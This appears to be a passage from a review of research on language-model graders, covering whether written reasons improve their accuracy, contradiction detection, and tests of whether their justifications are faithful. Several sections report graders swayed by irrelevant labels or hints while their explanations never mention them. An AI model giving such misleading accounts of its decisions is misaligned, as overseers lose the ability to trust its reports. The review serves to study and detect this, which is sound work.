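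Asking for reasons made small models much less accurate and GPT-4o slightly less accurate. On RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with the better answer marked, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 79.3% to 72.7%, and GPT-4o's fell from 88.0% to 87.4%. Most users take GPT-4o's single most likely score, and with that method, asking for reasons raised its accuracy slightly, from 84.0% to 85.1%.

RewardBench measures accuracy against an answer key. Wang, Zhang and Choi also used MT-Bench, where the labels are human votes. GPT-4o did about equally well on it whether it gave reasons (83.6%) or not (83.2%). They kept only the 1,132 of 1,814 comparisons on which the human judges were unanimous, so these figures don't show how giving reasons affects agreement when people disagree with each other.

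A grader can recover some of the lost uncertainty by writing several sets of reasons and averaging the scores. In the invented example, if six out of ten sets mention no problem and four mention the contradiction, the average is 0.6 × 4.95 + 0.4 × 2.00 = 3.77, close to the original 3.75. Chiang and Lee averaged 20 ratings, while Wang, Zhang and Choi used one set of reasons per judgment. This difference may partly explain why they reached opposite conclusions.

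Losing the doubt can be good in a consistency check, because a text either contains a contradiction or doesn't, whereas people can reasonably disagree about which chatbot answer is better. If the grader's reasons quote both contradictory passages, moving from 3.75 to 2 is an improvement. The value of writing reasons first in these checks should therefore depend on how often it helps the grader find the error.

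### Where explicit checking pays

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, also used RewardBench but reached the opposite conclusion from Wang, Zhang and Choi. They tested small Qwen 3 models, which can answer with or without a reasoning trace. Switching reasoning on raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy by 10.5 points and increased the computation it used by 82%. Showing it seven worked examples instead raised accuracy by 4.5 points and took eight times the original computation.

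The gains in accuracy ranged from 1.0 point on ordinary chat and 3.5 on safety to 18.7 on difficult chat questions and 19.0 on reasoning tasks. On safety, a written list of criteria gave higher accuracy than reasoning (95.3% against 87.7%). Even with reasoning, the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 46.6% on the difficult chat questions, which is worse than guessing.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Jayarao and colleagues had the grader choose between two answers, and Wang, Zhang and Choi also found that reasons helped small models in that format. With reasons, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy was 10.0 points higher when they took its most likely choice, but only 5.6 points higher when they used its probabilities. Jayarao and colleagues didn't use probabilities, and doing so might have produced part of their 10.5-point gain without any reasoning.

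In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on three sets of answer pairs, with reasoning on and off. Reasoning raised accuracy against the answer keys most in mathematics and coding. On safety and knowledge questions, accuracy rose little and sometimes fell. Larger models gained less from reasoning.

They identified three patterns from individual cases. Reasoning helps when the grader has to verify something, such as an intermediate step. It is redundant when the right choice is obvious from the surface of the text. It does harm when the grader widens the question to include irrelevant considerations, much as o3-mini defended imaginary plot holes when it reasoned for longer. The accuracy figures support the first two patterns well. The evidence for the third is a set of selected examples, which show that the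 harm occurs but not how often.

A test against human judgments gives similar evidence. *JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained graders by rewarding them for reasoning and then scoring two answers correctly. On about 1,000 comparisons labelled by people, the 7-billion-parameter grader agreed with the human labels 78.3% of the time, compared with 73.6% for the same model with ordinary training on examples. The two versions differ in training method as well as in reasoning, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap.

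The gain was largest in the subject areas with the most questions that need reasoning. That trend is based on only five areas, and it is labelled negative in the graph's caption but is positive in the printed equation and the text. Chen and colleagues also tried rewarding longer reasoning, but length by itself didn't help. Agreement stayed the same and F1 fell from 75.1% to 71.3%.

### Checking summaries against human ratings

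The comparisons so far mostly concern chatbot answers. Larionov, Takeshita and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 vs. o3-mini*, tested reasoning models on a job much closer to consistency checking. They used the same collection of human-rated news summaries as Chiang and Lee, and compared each reasoning model with a similar model that doesn't reason. The figures are Kendall's tau with the human ratings of whether a summary is consistent with its article:

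| Model without reasoning | Tau | Reasoning model | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.331 | DeepSeek-R1 | 0.565 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.449 | R1 Qwen 32B | 0.540 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.293 | R1 Llama 70B | 0.228 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.312 | R1 Llama 8B | 0.251 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.430 | o3-mini, high effort | 0.242 |

Reasoning models agreed with human raters more than their non-reasoning counterparts did in two pairs and less in three. The pair of o3-mini and GPT-4o-mini is the least informative, because the two models differ in more than reasoning. Raising o3-mini's reasoning effort from low to high only increased its tau from 0.237 to 0.242.

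DeepSeek's results fit the idea that reasoning helps with checking. R1, the reasoning model, agreed with people much more than V3 did on consistency, which a grader has to verify against the article. It agreed with them much less on fluency (0.157 against 0.356 for V3), which a reader notices at once. The Llama and OpenAI pairs don't follow this pattern. In all five pairs, the model without reasoning agreed more with people on average across consistency, fluency, coherence and relevance.

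### Contradictions

If reasoning helps mainly with explicit checking, how much it helps a grader detect a contradiction should depend on the kind of contradiction. "The board approved the plan" and "the board rejected the plan" conflict directly, so reasoning should add little once the grader has found both sentences. It should help more when the grader must infer the conflict or first search a long text for the two passages.

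Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025), in *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems*, tested this directly. They planted contradictions in sets of encyclopedia passages, within one document, between two, or among three. They then asked four models whether each set contained conflicting information, with and without the instruction "Think step by step before answering". Of the 1,867 sets, 700 had no planted contradiction. The false-alarm rates below follow from the published precision and recall:

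| Model | Recall: without → with the instruction | False alarms: without → with | Contradictions within one document found: without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 29.6% → 56.6% | 5.4% → 4.9% | 21.0% → 45.4% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 3.6% → 34.4% | 0.6% → 3.1% | 2.3% → 20.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53.5% → 19.8% | 8.2% → 0.4% | 33.3% → 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0% → 30.1% | 0.4% → 21.6% | 0.7% → 22.5% |

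With the instruction, Claude 3 Sonnet clearly improved, finding nearly twice as many contradictions without raising more false alarms. Llama 3.1 8B's recall rose slightly more than Sonnet's, but mostly because it answered "yes" more often. It now flagged 30.1% of the sets with a contradiction and 21.6% of those without one, so its verdicts did little to distinguish the two.

Llama 3.3 70B became far more cautious about reporting contradictions, and missed almost every one within a single document. Its reasoning may have produced explanations that reconciled the passages, but Gokul and colleagues didn't analyse it. The same short instruction helped another capable model, so anyone who wants to use it should first test it on their own grader.

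These results measure accuracy against an answer key, which is doubtful for contradictions that involve three documents. Two annotators reviewed 40 of those contradictions and recognised a conflict in only 17. The figures for single documents avoid that problem, but all four models are old.

*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, 2026) tested 16 open models on artificial logic puzzles. Each puzzle contained a chain of rules such as "if A then B, if B then C", the fact that A holds, and a statement that one of the intermediate steps is false. The models had to say whether the end of the chain was true, false or indeterminate, and only "indeterminate" counted as correct. Models without special training in reasoning scored about zero, even though most models could follow consistent chains of 128 steps. Reasoning models did better but remained unreliable.

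To detect this kind of conflict, a model has to derive the intermediate step and compare it with the statement that denies it, so we would expect reasoning to help. But the prompt didn't include an instruction to answer "indeterminate" when the rules conflicted, so a model could detect the contradiction, follow the chain anyway and score zero. The gap therefore partly reflects how models interpreted the instructions. The two groups also contain mostly different models.

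### Numbers and unsupported claims

Reasoning should help graders most with numerical inconsistencies, because finding them takes the kind of step-by-step work on which graders gained most in *Reasoning Is Not Free*. Results on financial documents are consistent with this, as reasoning more than doubled Qwen3-14B's precision on errors that involve financial reasoning. That category also includes conflicting clauses, so the figure doesn't measure numerical errors alone.

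A model with room to calculate may still not check the figures. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), sources with impossible statistics influenced every model tested about as much as sources with valid ones, whether reasoning was on or off. The experiment measured how much sources swayed the models, not whether the models could find errors when asked. Still, the result is a good reason to tell a grader to recalculate totals and percentages.

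For unsupported claims, the prediction is mixed. A grader can use its reasoning to list the evidence a claim would need and explicitly check for each item. It can also use its reasoning to recall outside facts that make the claim seem plausible, or to demand evidence the claim doesn't need. The split results on news summaries roughly fit this prediction.

*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) reports that Qwen3 models with reasoning located false passages more accurately on one test set and caught more of them on another. But in its examples, the models check dates, places and affiliations partly from memory. Such fact-checking might not help a grader decide whether a document supports its own conclusion.

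Telling a grader what to look for may matter more than having it reason. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested how well models detect errors planted in step-by-step arguments. The prompt hardly affected how well they detected contradictions. Detection of missing steps, which resemble missing support, rose from 31% with a general prompt to 79% with a list of error types, while false alarms stayed at 20%. A prompt that asked specifically about missing steps raised detection to 90% but also raised false alarms to 50%.

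### When "no reasons" contains reasons

All these comparisons need a baseline in which the grader doesn't reason, which is hard to ensure. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) examined 20 published comparisons between reasoning and direct answers. In 16 of them, nothing stopped the model from writing out its reasoning in the direct answer too.

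The researchers measured how much this matters on mathematics and logic questions. To force an answer without reasoning, they wrote its opening words for the model and cut it off after at most 16 more tokens. They compared this with asking for only the final answer. On competition mathematics, Qwen4-Max, a commercial model, scored 2.7 points higher with written reasoning than when asked for only the answer, and 16.0 points higher than when forced to answer without reasoning. When asked for only the answer, it had still written long responses to 79% of the questions.

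Nobody seems to have repeated this with graders, but the same problem could affect them. Gokul and colleagues' baseline prompt only left out "Think step by step", so the models could still have reasoned before answering. If they did, the measured benefit to the Claude models is too low, but that wouldn't explain why Llama 3.3 did worse when told to think step by step.

Ariel and colleagues also note that users can no longer switch off reasoning in the current flagship models of three leading developers. They can still choose how much reasoning to use and whether to ask for a visible justification. The older comparisons of grading with and without reasons are mainly useful to people who run smaller or open models.

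### Inferring the reasons behind human ratings

A grader might also agree better with people if it learned their reasons as well as their ratings. Raters seldom write their reasons down, because it takes much longer than choosing a number. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Judge's Eyes*, had language models guess them. The method works as follows:

1. Give a reasoning model the text and the guidelines the human raters used, and have it reason and rate the text 16 times.
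2. Discard every attempt whose rating differs from the human one.
3. Keep the reasoning from the first attempt that matches.

They trained small graders to produce the surviving reasoning along with the rating. For large models that they couldn't retrain, they had a language model condense the reasoning into more detailed rating guidelines. The table shows Kendall's tau between the graders' ratings and human ratings when the reasoning came from DeepSeek-R1. The average covers eight kinds of rating of stories, essays, summaries, translations and chatbot answers.

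| Grader | Average of eight ratings | Consistency of news summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Small grader, before training | 0.197 | 0.141 |
| Small grader, trained on ratings alone | 0.191 | 0.193 |
| Small grader, trained on ratings and inferred reasons | 0.281 | 0.276 |
| Four large graders, original guidelines | 0.316 | 0.166 |
| Four large graders, refined guidelines | 0.361 | 0.188 |

On average, training on the inferred reasons clearly improved agreement with people, while training on the ratings alone didn't. The comparison doesn't entirely isolate the effect of the reasons, because the grader trained on ratings alone also answered without reasoning first. Its training data also apparently combined all the tasks, while the other graders trained on one task at a time.

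The evidence is weaker for consistency, where neither improvement in tau was statistically significant. The small grader's ranking of the summaries moved closer to people's, but its scores moved further away, with the mean squared error rising from 2.90 to 3.48. Agreement among the four large graders (GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1), measured by intraclass correlation, rose from 0.405 to 0.501, while their agreement with people rose only from 0.150 to 0.178. Clearer guidelines can make graders share an interpretation that human raters don't hold.

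When a model's rating matches a person's, that is weak evidence that the model guessed the person's reasons. Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments*, paid raters to explain their judgments of whether answers about a news article were complete. People sometimes gave different ratings for the same reason. Several noted that one answer left out the danger to sherpas, but they disagreed on whether the omission was minor or major. Others gave the same rating for different reasons. The reasons a model infers can therefore bring its ratings closer to human ones even if they aren't the reasons the raters had.

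Wadhwa and colleagues instead used explanations written by the human raters. GPT-4 converted each person's rating and explanation into a score out of 100, following a fixed list of deductions. This brought the scores closer to those that experts assigned from the same explanations and list. The raters' agreement with each other stayed about the same, which makes sense if some of their disagreement was genuine.

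### When the text arrives with its own reasons

A grader may also receive reasoning that someone else wrote, which differs from giving its own reasons because the attached reasoning is part of what it has to judge. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026), models answered factual questions and other models judged whether each answer was correct. The graders saw either the answer alone or the answer with the reasoning that had led to it, and they returned only a verdict.

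In one set of questions, 23.2% of the answers were correct according to the answer key. These are the results for a weaker and a stronger grader:

| Grader | Answers passed: alone → with reasoning | Verdicts that were right: alone → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.8% → 88.0% | 58.2% → 33.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.0% → 18.8% | 75.8% → 84.0% |

With the reasoning attached, Qwen3-8B passed 86% of the wrong answers, up from 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the reasoning to find mistakes and passed 8% of the wrong answers, down from 29%, but it also wrongly rejected 44% of the correct answers, up from 9%. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote both the answers and the reasoning, every grader, including the strong ones, passed more answers after reading the reasoning.

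Part of the effect must have come from how smoothly the reasoning read. Tu and colleagues inserted true but irrelevant statements, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun, at the start of the reasoning. In one test, Qwen3-8B passed 91.0% of answers with the original reasoning and 61.0% with the interrupted version.

Reports and research papers also contain arguments for their conclusions, and a weak grader could be persuaded by a fluent argument that doesn't support the claim. Similarly, when a second grader reviews the errors a first one reported, it may approve a false alarm if it sees the first grader's justification and finds it well written. It would be safer to show the second grader only the quoted passages, let it reach its own verdict, and then compare the two verdicts.

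## Do justifications show what the decision rested on?

Suppose we correct the total in the first library report to 105 and delete the claim about private tuition. The only fault left is the contradiction between "adults who had never taken one of its courses" and the participants in their second year. Suppose also that the file includes a note saying a trainee wrote the report. A grader calls the report inconsistent and quotes the two conflicting sentences. An editor will check them, find a real contradiction and accept the justification. Yet the same grader might have passed the report if the note had named the chief editor as the report's author. The verdict would then have depended on the note, which the justification doesn't mention.

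The justification is convincing but unfaithful, and the editor can't discover this by reading it more carefully, because everything it says about the report is true. To find out what produced the verdict, a tester has to change the input. The tester can add a cue, such as the note about the author, and check whether the verdict changes without the justification mentioning the cue. The tester can also change the passage that the grader cited and check whether the verdict changes accordingly.

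### Adding a cue

Turpin, Michael, Perez and Bowman popularised the cue test in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They biased models towards an answer, and the models justified that answer in their step-by-step reasoning without mentioning the bias. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues gave reasoning models a hint about the answer. The models often followed the hint but rarely mentioned it in their reasoning traces.

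Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, ran the test on six graders. Each grader chose the better of two texts and briefly explained why. The texts were answers to factual questions or short stories, with 100 pairs of each. After the texts came invented labels, such as a statement that one dated from 2025 and the other from 1950. The researchers then swapped the labels and asked again. The table shows some of the results:

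| Labels | Grader and material | Shift towards the favoured label | Reasons that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 or 1950 | GPT-4o, answers | 30 points | 0% |
| 2025 or 1950 | Qwen3-235B, answers | 32 points | 57% |
| 2025 or 1950 | Claude 3 Haiku, stories | 71 points | 0% |
| Educated or uneducated author | Qwen3-235B, stories | 74 points | 13% |
| Black or white author | Qwen3-235B, answers | 3 points | 46% |

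The shift is the change in how often the grader picked the first text. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), an earlier and smaller study, gives the counts behind GPT-4o's 30-point shift. GPT-4o chose the first answer 72 times out of 100 when it was labelled 2025, and 42 times when it was labelled 1950. At least 30 verdicts must have changed, and more if some changed in the other direction. Because changes in opposite directions cancel out, a shift near zero, such as those for gender labels, doesn't prove that the label had no effect on individual verdicts.

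A scientific explanation from 1950 could well be out of date, so a grader that prefers a newer one may be using sensible background knowledge. But that doesn't justify using dates to choose between stories. All six graders are now old, and they chose between texts instead of looking for contradictions, so the sizes of these shifts are a poor guide to current consistency graders.

### Comparing influence with mentions

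The last row of the table shows the opposite failure. Qwen3-235B's justifications often mentioned the author's ethnicity, although that label barely affected its choices overall. Justifications can mislead by citing a factor that had little overall influence, as well as by omitting one that mattered.

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, designed a measure that covers both failures. In their opening example, they asked GPT-3.5 which of two applicants was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman. Across 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the genders and left everything else the same, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and character but never gender.

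Their method has another model list the concepts in a question, such as age or gender, and rewrite the question with one concept changed at a time. The effect of a concept is the average, over its alternative values, of

D(P′ ‖ P) = Σ P′(y) ln(P′(y) / P(y))

Here P is the distribution of answers to the original question and P′ the distribution after the change. The measure, called Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the two distributions are the same. For gender in the nursing example, it is 0.70 ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 ln(0.30/0.74), or about 0.42. Faithfulness is the Pearson correlation between the concepts' effects and how often the explanations imply that each concept mattered.

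For a consistency grader, the figures might look like this:

| Feature of the report | Effect on the verdict | Justifications that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| The contradiction about returning participants | 0.6 | 90% |
| The wrong total | 0.3 | 40% |
| The note that a trainee wrote it | 0.5 | 0% |

The correlation is about 0.39, but it would be almost exactly 1 if the note had no effect. Real questions often contain only a few concepts, so a correlation for a single question is unreliable. Matton and colleagues therefore pool information across a whole dataset.

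They applied the method to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On questions designed to reveal social bias, some explanations hid the influence of that bias on the answer. On medical questions, some were misleading about which evidence had affected the answer.

### Repairing the cited passage

In the library report with one contradiction, the grader cited the sentence about adults who had never taken a course. We can repair it by deleting "who had never taken one of its courses" and ask the same question again. If the verdict rested on the contradiction, it should change to "consistent". Two further edits help to interpret the result:

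| Edit | Expected verdict | If the grader does something else |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the cited sentence | Consistent | It may have relied on something else, or found another error |
| Reword the cited sentence but keep the contradiction | Inconsistent | It may have reacted to the wording |
| Change an unrelated sentence by about as much | Inconsistent | Any edit may be enough to change its verdict |

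Graders sometimes give different verdicts on the same text, so a tester should run the grader several times on each version. Suppose it returns "inconsistent" in nine out of ten runs on the original, two out of ten after the repair and nine out of ten after the unrelated edit. That is good evidence that its verdict depended on the cited sentence. It doesn't prove that the grader detected the contradiction, because a grader that flagged the same sentence for a bad reason could produce the same results.

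An unchanged verdict is harder to interpret because the document may contain another error. If we had left the wrong total of 115 in the report, "inconsistent" would still be correct after the repair. The grader may have detected both errors and cited only one, in which case its justification is incomplete but not false. To allow for this, the tester can repair everything the grader cited, then check whether the document still contains an error.

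No published study seems to have done this for graders that look for contradictions. It wouldn't be difficult with planted errors, because the tester has the original sentence and can put it back.

The closest test comes from *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), in which language models decided whether patients were eligible for a clinical trial and gave reasons for any rejection. The researchers edited the patient's record so that those reasons no longer applied, then asked again. GPT-5 changed its verdict to "eligible" in 59.5% of cases, and five systems built on GPT-4.1 did so in 26.6% to 65.0%. Asking one of these five systems to list the changes that would make the patient eligible raised its rate only from 48.9% to 57.7%.

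Some of the unchanged verdicts may have been correct. A language model made the edits and another discarded those it judged bad, but a clinician judged only about 80% of a sample of the remaining edits valid. Even if GPT-5 never changed its verdict after an invalid edit, it would have changed its verdict after about 74% of the valid ones (59.5/80). It would still have kept about a quarter of its rejections after its stated reasons were removed. The test can't distinguish between a model that left out a further reason and one whose stated reasons had no influence on its verdict.

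The same study describes a system that avoids the problem. A language model extracts conditions and a logic program computes the verdict from them, so the reasons determine the verdict, though the model can still extract the wrong conditions. A consistency grader could similarly use a calculation to determine its verdict on totals and percentages.

*Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026) tested legal reasoning by replacing the law or precedent behind a verdict with an unrelated one, without changing the facts of the case. Seven open models named the correct authority in 66.7% to 100% of their justifications. The replacement changed the verdict in only 43.3% to 50.0% of cases on questions about contracts, and in 0% to 21.7% on one set of case-law questions. These figures are limited evidence of unfaithfulness, because removing the right law takes away support for a verdict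 without supporting the opposite one, and the facts alone may make the original verdict the best guess. Repairing a contradiction is a cleaner test because it changes the correct answer.

### Is reasoning unfaithful if it leaves out a hint?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (December 2025), Zaman and Srivastava object to the usual reading of cue tests. They argue that a reasoning trace will always leave things out because it compresses a very complicated computation into a short text. A trace that doesn't mention a hint is incomplete, but the steps it does contain may still have contributed to the answer.

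Zaman and Srivastava gave three small models multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is" followed by a letter. When the models switched to the suggested answer, at least 80% of their reasoning traces didn't mention the hint. They then replaced each of those traces with three dots. In many settings this changed the answer more than 20% of the time, and in one setting 60%. The traces must have affected the answer in those cases, even though they left out the hint.

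A hint can also affect the answer through the written reasoning. If a professor recommends answer B, a model might recall only facts that favour B, write them down and then choose B because of them. Zaman and Srivastava report that part of a hint's influence passes through reasoning traces that never mention it.

Their evidence from repeated sampling is less convincing. They generated 128 traces per question and calculated the chance that at least one in a group of k would mention the hint. Let n be the number of traces that switched to the hinted answer and c the number of those that mention the hint. The chance is

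1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k traces from n. With the professor's hint, the chance for the model Gemma 3 4B rose to almost 0.9 at k = 16. The two other models stayed below 0.5, and with hints hidden in metadata or in the marking of the answers, taking more samples made little difference.

A 0.9 chance that at least one of 16 traces mentions the hint is possible even if each trace mentions it only 13% of the time, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ is about 0.89. The result shows that the model can mention the hint, but a person using a grader normally reads one justification, which at that rate would usually leave the hint out.

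Part of this dispute is about the word "faithful". Zaman and Srivastava are right that a missing hint doesn't make the rest of a trace irrelevant. But someone who relies on a grader needs to know whether a label changed the verdict. By that standard, a justification fails if it gives three real influences but leaves out the decisive one. The graders that Marioriyad and colleagues tested had to keep their reasons brief, which may explain some of their omissions. A tester could check this by asking for every factor that affected the choice.

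### Fixing the evidence before the score

If a grader can change its reasons to suit a verdict, one remedy is to make it write down its evidence first and forbid changes. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested this with five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters: Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen 2.5 and Zephyr. Each grader compared two summaries of the same document, chose the better one or declared a tie, and explained its verdict.

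For most of the tests, the same language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so neither should have been clearly better. Two people who checked 100 pairs called 94 and 92 of them ties. The graders saw the pairs under five conditions:

- **Blind:** no labels.
- **True:** summary 1 has a label saying that a language model wrote it, and summary 2 a label saying that an older kind of program did. (The name is loose, since a language model wrote both.)
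- **Flipped:** the two labels trade places.
- **Placebo:** the summaries have badges that sound credible but contain no information.
- **Reveal-after:** the grader judges with flipped labels, then sees the true ones and can revise its verdict.

Tapwal and colleagues compared three prompts. The plain prompt asks for a verdict and a short explanation. The criteria prompt also tells the grader to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. The third method, Proof-Before-Preference, fixes the evidence in three steps:

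1. The grader writes notes on each summary for each of the four criteria, quoting the passages that support them. It gives no scores or verdict yet.
2. The notes are now final. Using only these notes, the grader scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion.
3. It adds up the scores to reach a verdict, and justifies the verdict by referring to the notes.

To measure how far labels influenced verdicts, Tapwal and colleagues compared each labelled condition with the blind one:

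label share = T / (T + O + E)

T is the increase in verdicts for the summary that the labels favour, the one supposedly written by a language model. O is the increase in verdicts for the other summary, and E is the increase in ties. A decrease counts as zero. The table gives the reported ranges across the five graders:

| Measure | Plain prompt | Criteria prompt | Evidence fixed first |
|---|---|---|---|
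| Ties without labels | 0% | 71–84% | 82–94% |
| Label share, true labels | 1.00 | 0.91–1.00 | 0.00–0.77 |
| Label share, flipped labels | About 0 | Low for some, about 1.00 for Qwen | Mostly near 0 |
| Verdicts revised after the true labels appeared | 76–85% | 76–82% | 5–22% |
| Shift towards a summary padded with extra words | 4–11 points | 9–14 points | 0–2 points |
| Shift towards a summary with a more confident tone | 4–11 points | 8–14 points | 0–2 points |

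Fixing the evidence seems to make graders much harder to influence. Wordy or confident writing seems to influence them slightly more with the criteria prompt than with the plain prompt, although the ranges overlap.

### Did these graders follow the labels?

The label share measures the direction of a change and ignores its size. With the plain prompt, true labels raised the number of times Llama chose summary 1, the favoured summary, from 470 to 860 out of 1,000, for a label share of 1.00. With the evidence fixed first, the number rose only from 37 to 42, while ties and verdicts for summary 2 both fell, and the label share was again 1.00.

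The plain prompt's scores of 1.00 under true labels and about 0 under flipped ones are also puzzling. A grader that simply preferred whatever a language model had supposedly written would score high in both conditions. The counts for the plain prompt show how often each grader chose summary 1 out of 1,000 comparisons:

| Grader | No labels | Summary 1 labelled as a language model's | Summary 1 labelled as the older program's |
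|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 540 | 1,000 | 800 |
| Llama 3.1 | 470 | 860 | 760 |
| Mistral | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 460 | 750 | 750 |
| Zephyr | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Both sets of labels moved every grader towards summary 1. Swapping the labels, the test that Marioriyad and colleagues used, changed Gemma's total by 200 and Llama's by 100, but didn't change the other three. With the criteria prompt, no total for summary 1 changed by more than 22. The presence of labels clearly mattered, but there is little sign that their content did.

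Labels of any kind may have strengthened a preference for the summary shown first. But Tapwal and colleagues say they randomised the order, which should have prevented this, so they may have swapped the labels or counted the verdicts incorrectly. They also contradict themselves about which summary the flipped labels favour, giving summary 2 in the main text and summary 1 in an appendix caption. If the caption were right, the plain prompt's label share under flipped labels would be about 1.00 instead of 0.

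Several other figures don't match. With fixed evidence, Llama's label share is 1.00 by the printed counts, which is above the reported maximum of 0.77. By the same counts, Qwen's score with the criteria prompt and flipped labels should be 0 instead of about 1.00. Mistral's counts with fixed evidence add up to 1,005 in two conditions.

The revision rates are also hard to interpret. With the plain prompt and flipped labels, Mistral and Zephyr chose summary 1 every time. The true labels favour summary 1, yet after seeing them Mistral switched away from it in 76% of cases and Zephyr in 82%. Perhaps these small models often change their answer when a user follows up, whatever the follow-up contains. A tester could check this by asking them to reconsider with the same labels, but none of the five conditions does so.

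Fixing the evidence reduced revisions to between 5% and 22%. Tapwal and colleagues give no confidence intervals, but with 1,000 comparisons, chance could move a rate of 76% by only about three points, so the drop is far too large to be random. The frequent ties may explain much of it. A grader that always answered "tie" would never follow a label or revise a verdict, and it would be right about most of these pairs. But ties don't explain everything. With flipped labels, all but 77 of Gemma's 1,000 verdicts were ties. It then revised 22% of its verdicts, so at least about 140 ties must have turned into preferences even though the evidence was fixed.

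A better test would include pairs in which one summary really is worse. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) does something similar with scientific sentences. A model rewrites a sentence so that it claims more than its evidence supports, while keeping the facts, style and approximate length the same. According to *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026), the graders ignored superficial edits but also missed most of the edits that mattered. Anyone proposing a method that makes graders ignore labels should therefore also show that the graders still notice errors.

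The criteria prompt, as printed, asks for the verdict before the explanation, so the graders may not have reasoned about the criteria before deciding. It also tells them to consider fluency, which could favour a confident style. The plain prompt, as printed, allows a tie, but Tapwal and colleagues describe it as forcing a choice. If graders had to choose, even a slight influence could decide between two equally good summaries.

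The evidence about explanations is the weakest part. Tapwal and colleagues looked at cases in which the verdict stayed the same after the labels appeared, and measured how much the explanation changed. They represented each explanation as a list of numbers and calculated

drift = (1 − cosine similarity) / 2

The reported drift of 0.75 to 0.81 implies cosine similarities between −0.50 and −0.62. Such strongly negative similarities are implausible, because two explanations of the same verdict on the same texts should have much in common. The drift in the tests of writing style was between 0.08 and 0.28, which is much more believable. The higher figures may come from a different scale or may be the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold.

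Another measure scores an explanation 1 if its wording is closer to a description of the favoured label, 0 if it is closer to a description of the other label, and 0.5 if neither is closer. The highest average was about 0.43, for Mistral. An average below 0.5 means that more explanations were closer to the other label than to the favoured one, yet Tapwal and colleagues treat Mistral's average as the strongest sign of label-aligned explanations.

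### Do stronger models follow the evidence they list?

In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) tested newer graders on 150 real-world claims that a fact-checking dataset labels "conflicting evidence". The graders could choose that label and were instructed not to take a side when the evidence was mixed. GPT-5.6 Terra still answered "supported" or "refuted" for 44 of the claims, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so for 45.

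In a new conversation, Xu asked the same models whether the evidence contained both material support and material refutation, and asked them to quote each. GPT-5.6 Terra found both sides in 29 of its 44 cases, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of its 45. In those cases the models could evidently recognise the conflict when asked directly, although they may not have recognised it while choosing a verdict.

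Xu also had the models list the evidence for and against each claim before giving a verdict, which is close to what Tapwal and colleagues did. With this step, GPT-5.6 Terra took a side on 27 of the conflicting claims, and for 18 of them its own list contained evidence against its verdict. Claude Sonnet 5 took a side on 33, and its list contained evidence against its verdict for 23 of them. Listing the evidence seems to have reduced one-sided verdicts, but part of the improvement came from the models calling evidence "conflicting" when it all pointed the same way.

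These verdicts may still be faithful, since a grader can list a weak objection and reasonably decide that the evidence on the other side is much stronger. Xu planned an independent human check of the labels but didn't complete it, so we don't know how many of the 150 claims called for a neutral verdict. Still, the results show that a grader has a lot of freedom in how it weighs a fixed list of evidence. A consistency grader could likewise quote two conflicting passages, call the difference unimportant and pass the document, though the reader would then see the passages and could disagree.

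### Can a second grader audit the reasons?

Asking another model to check a justification takes much less work than editing the document and running the grader again. Arunkumar V tested how well this works for explanations of rejected requests. In one example, a family applying for public housing has too many assets and already owns a suitable home, either of which is enough for a rejection. A model explains only that the family's assets exceed the limit. This is true, but if the family reduces its assets and applies again, it will still be rejected because it owns a suitable home.

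Because fixed rules decide these requests, a program can determine exactly which explanations would help. Three graders, GPT-6 Luna, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8 27B, each rated 2,800 explanations of requests that had more than one possible ground for rejection. They gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5 for correctness. Between an explanation that could lead to approval and one that couldn't, their ratings favoured the better one only 56% to 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

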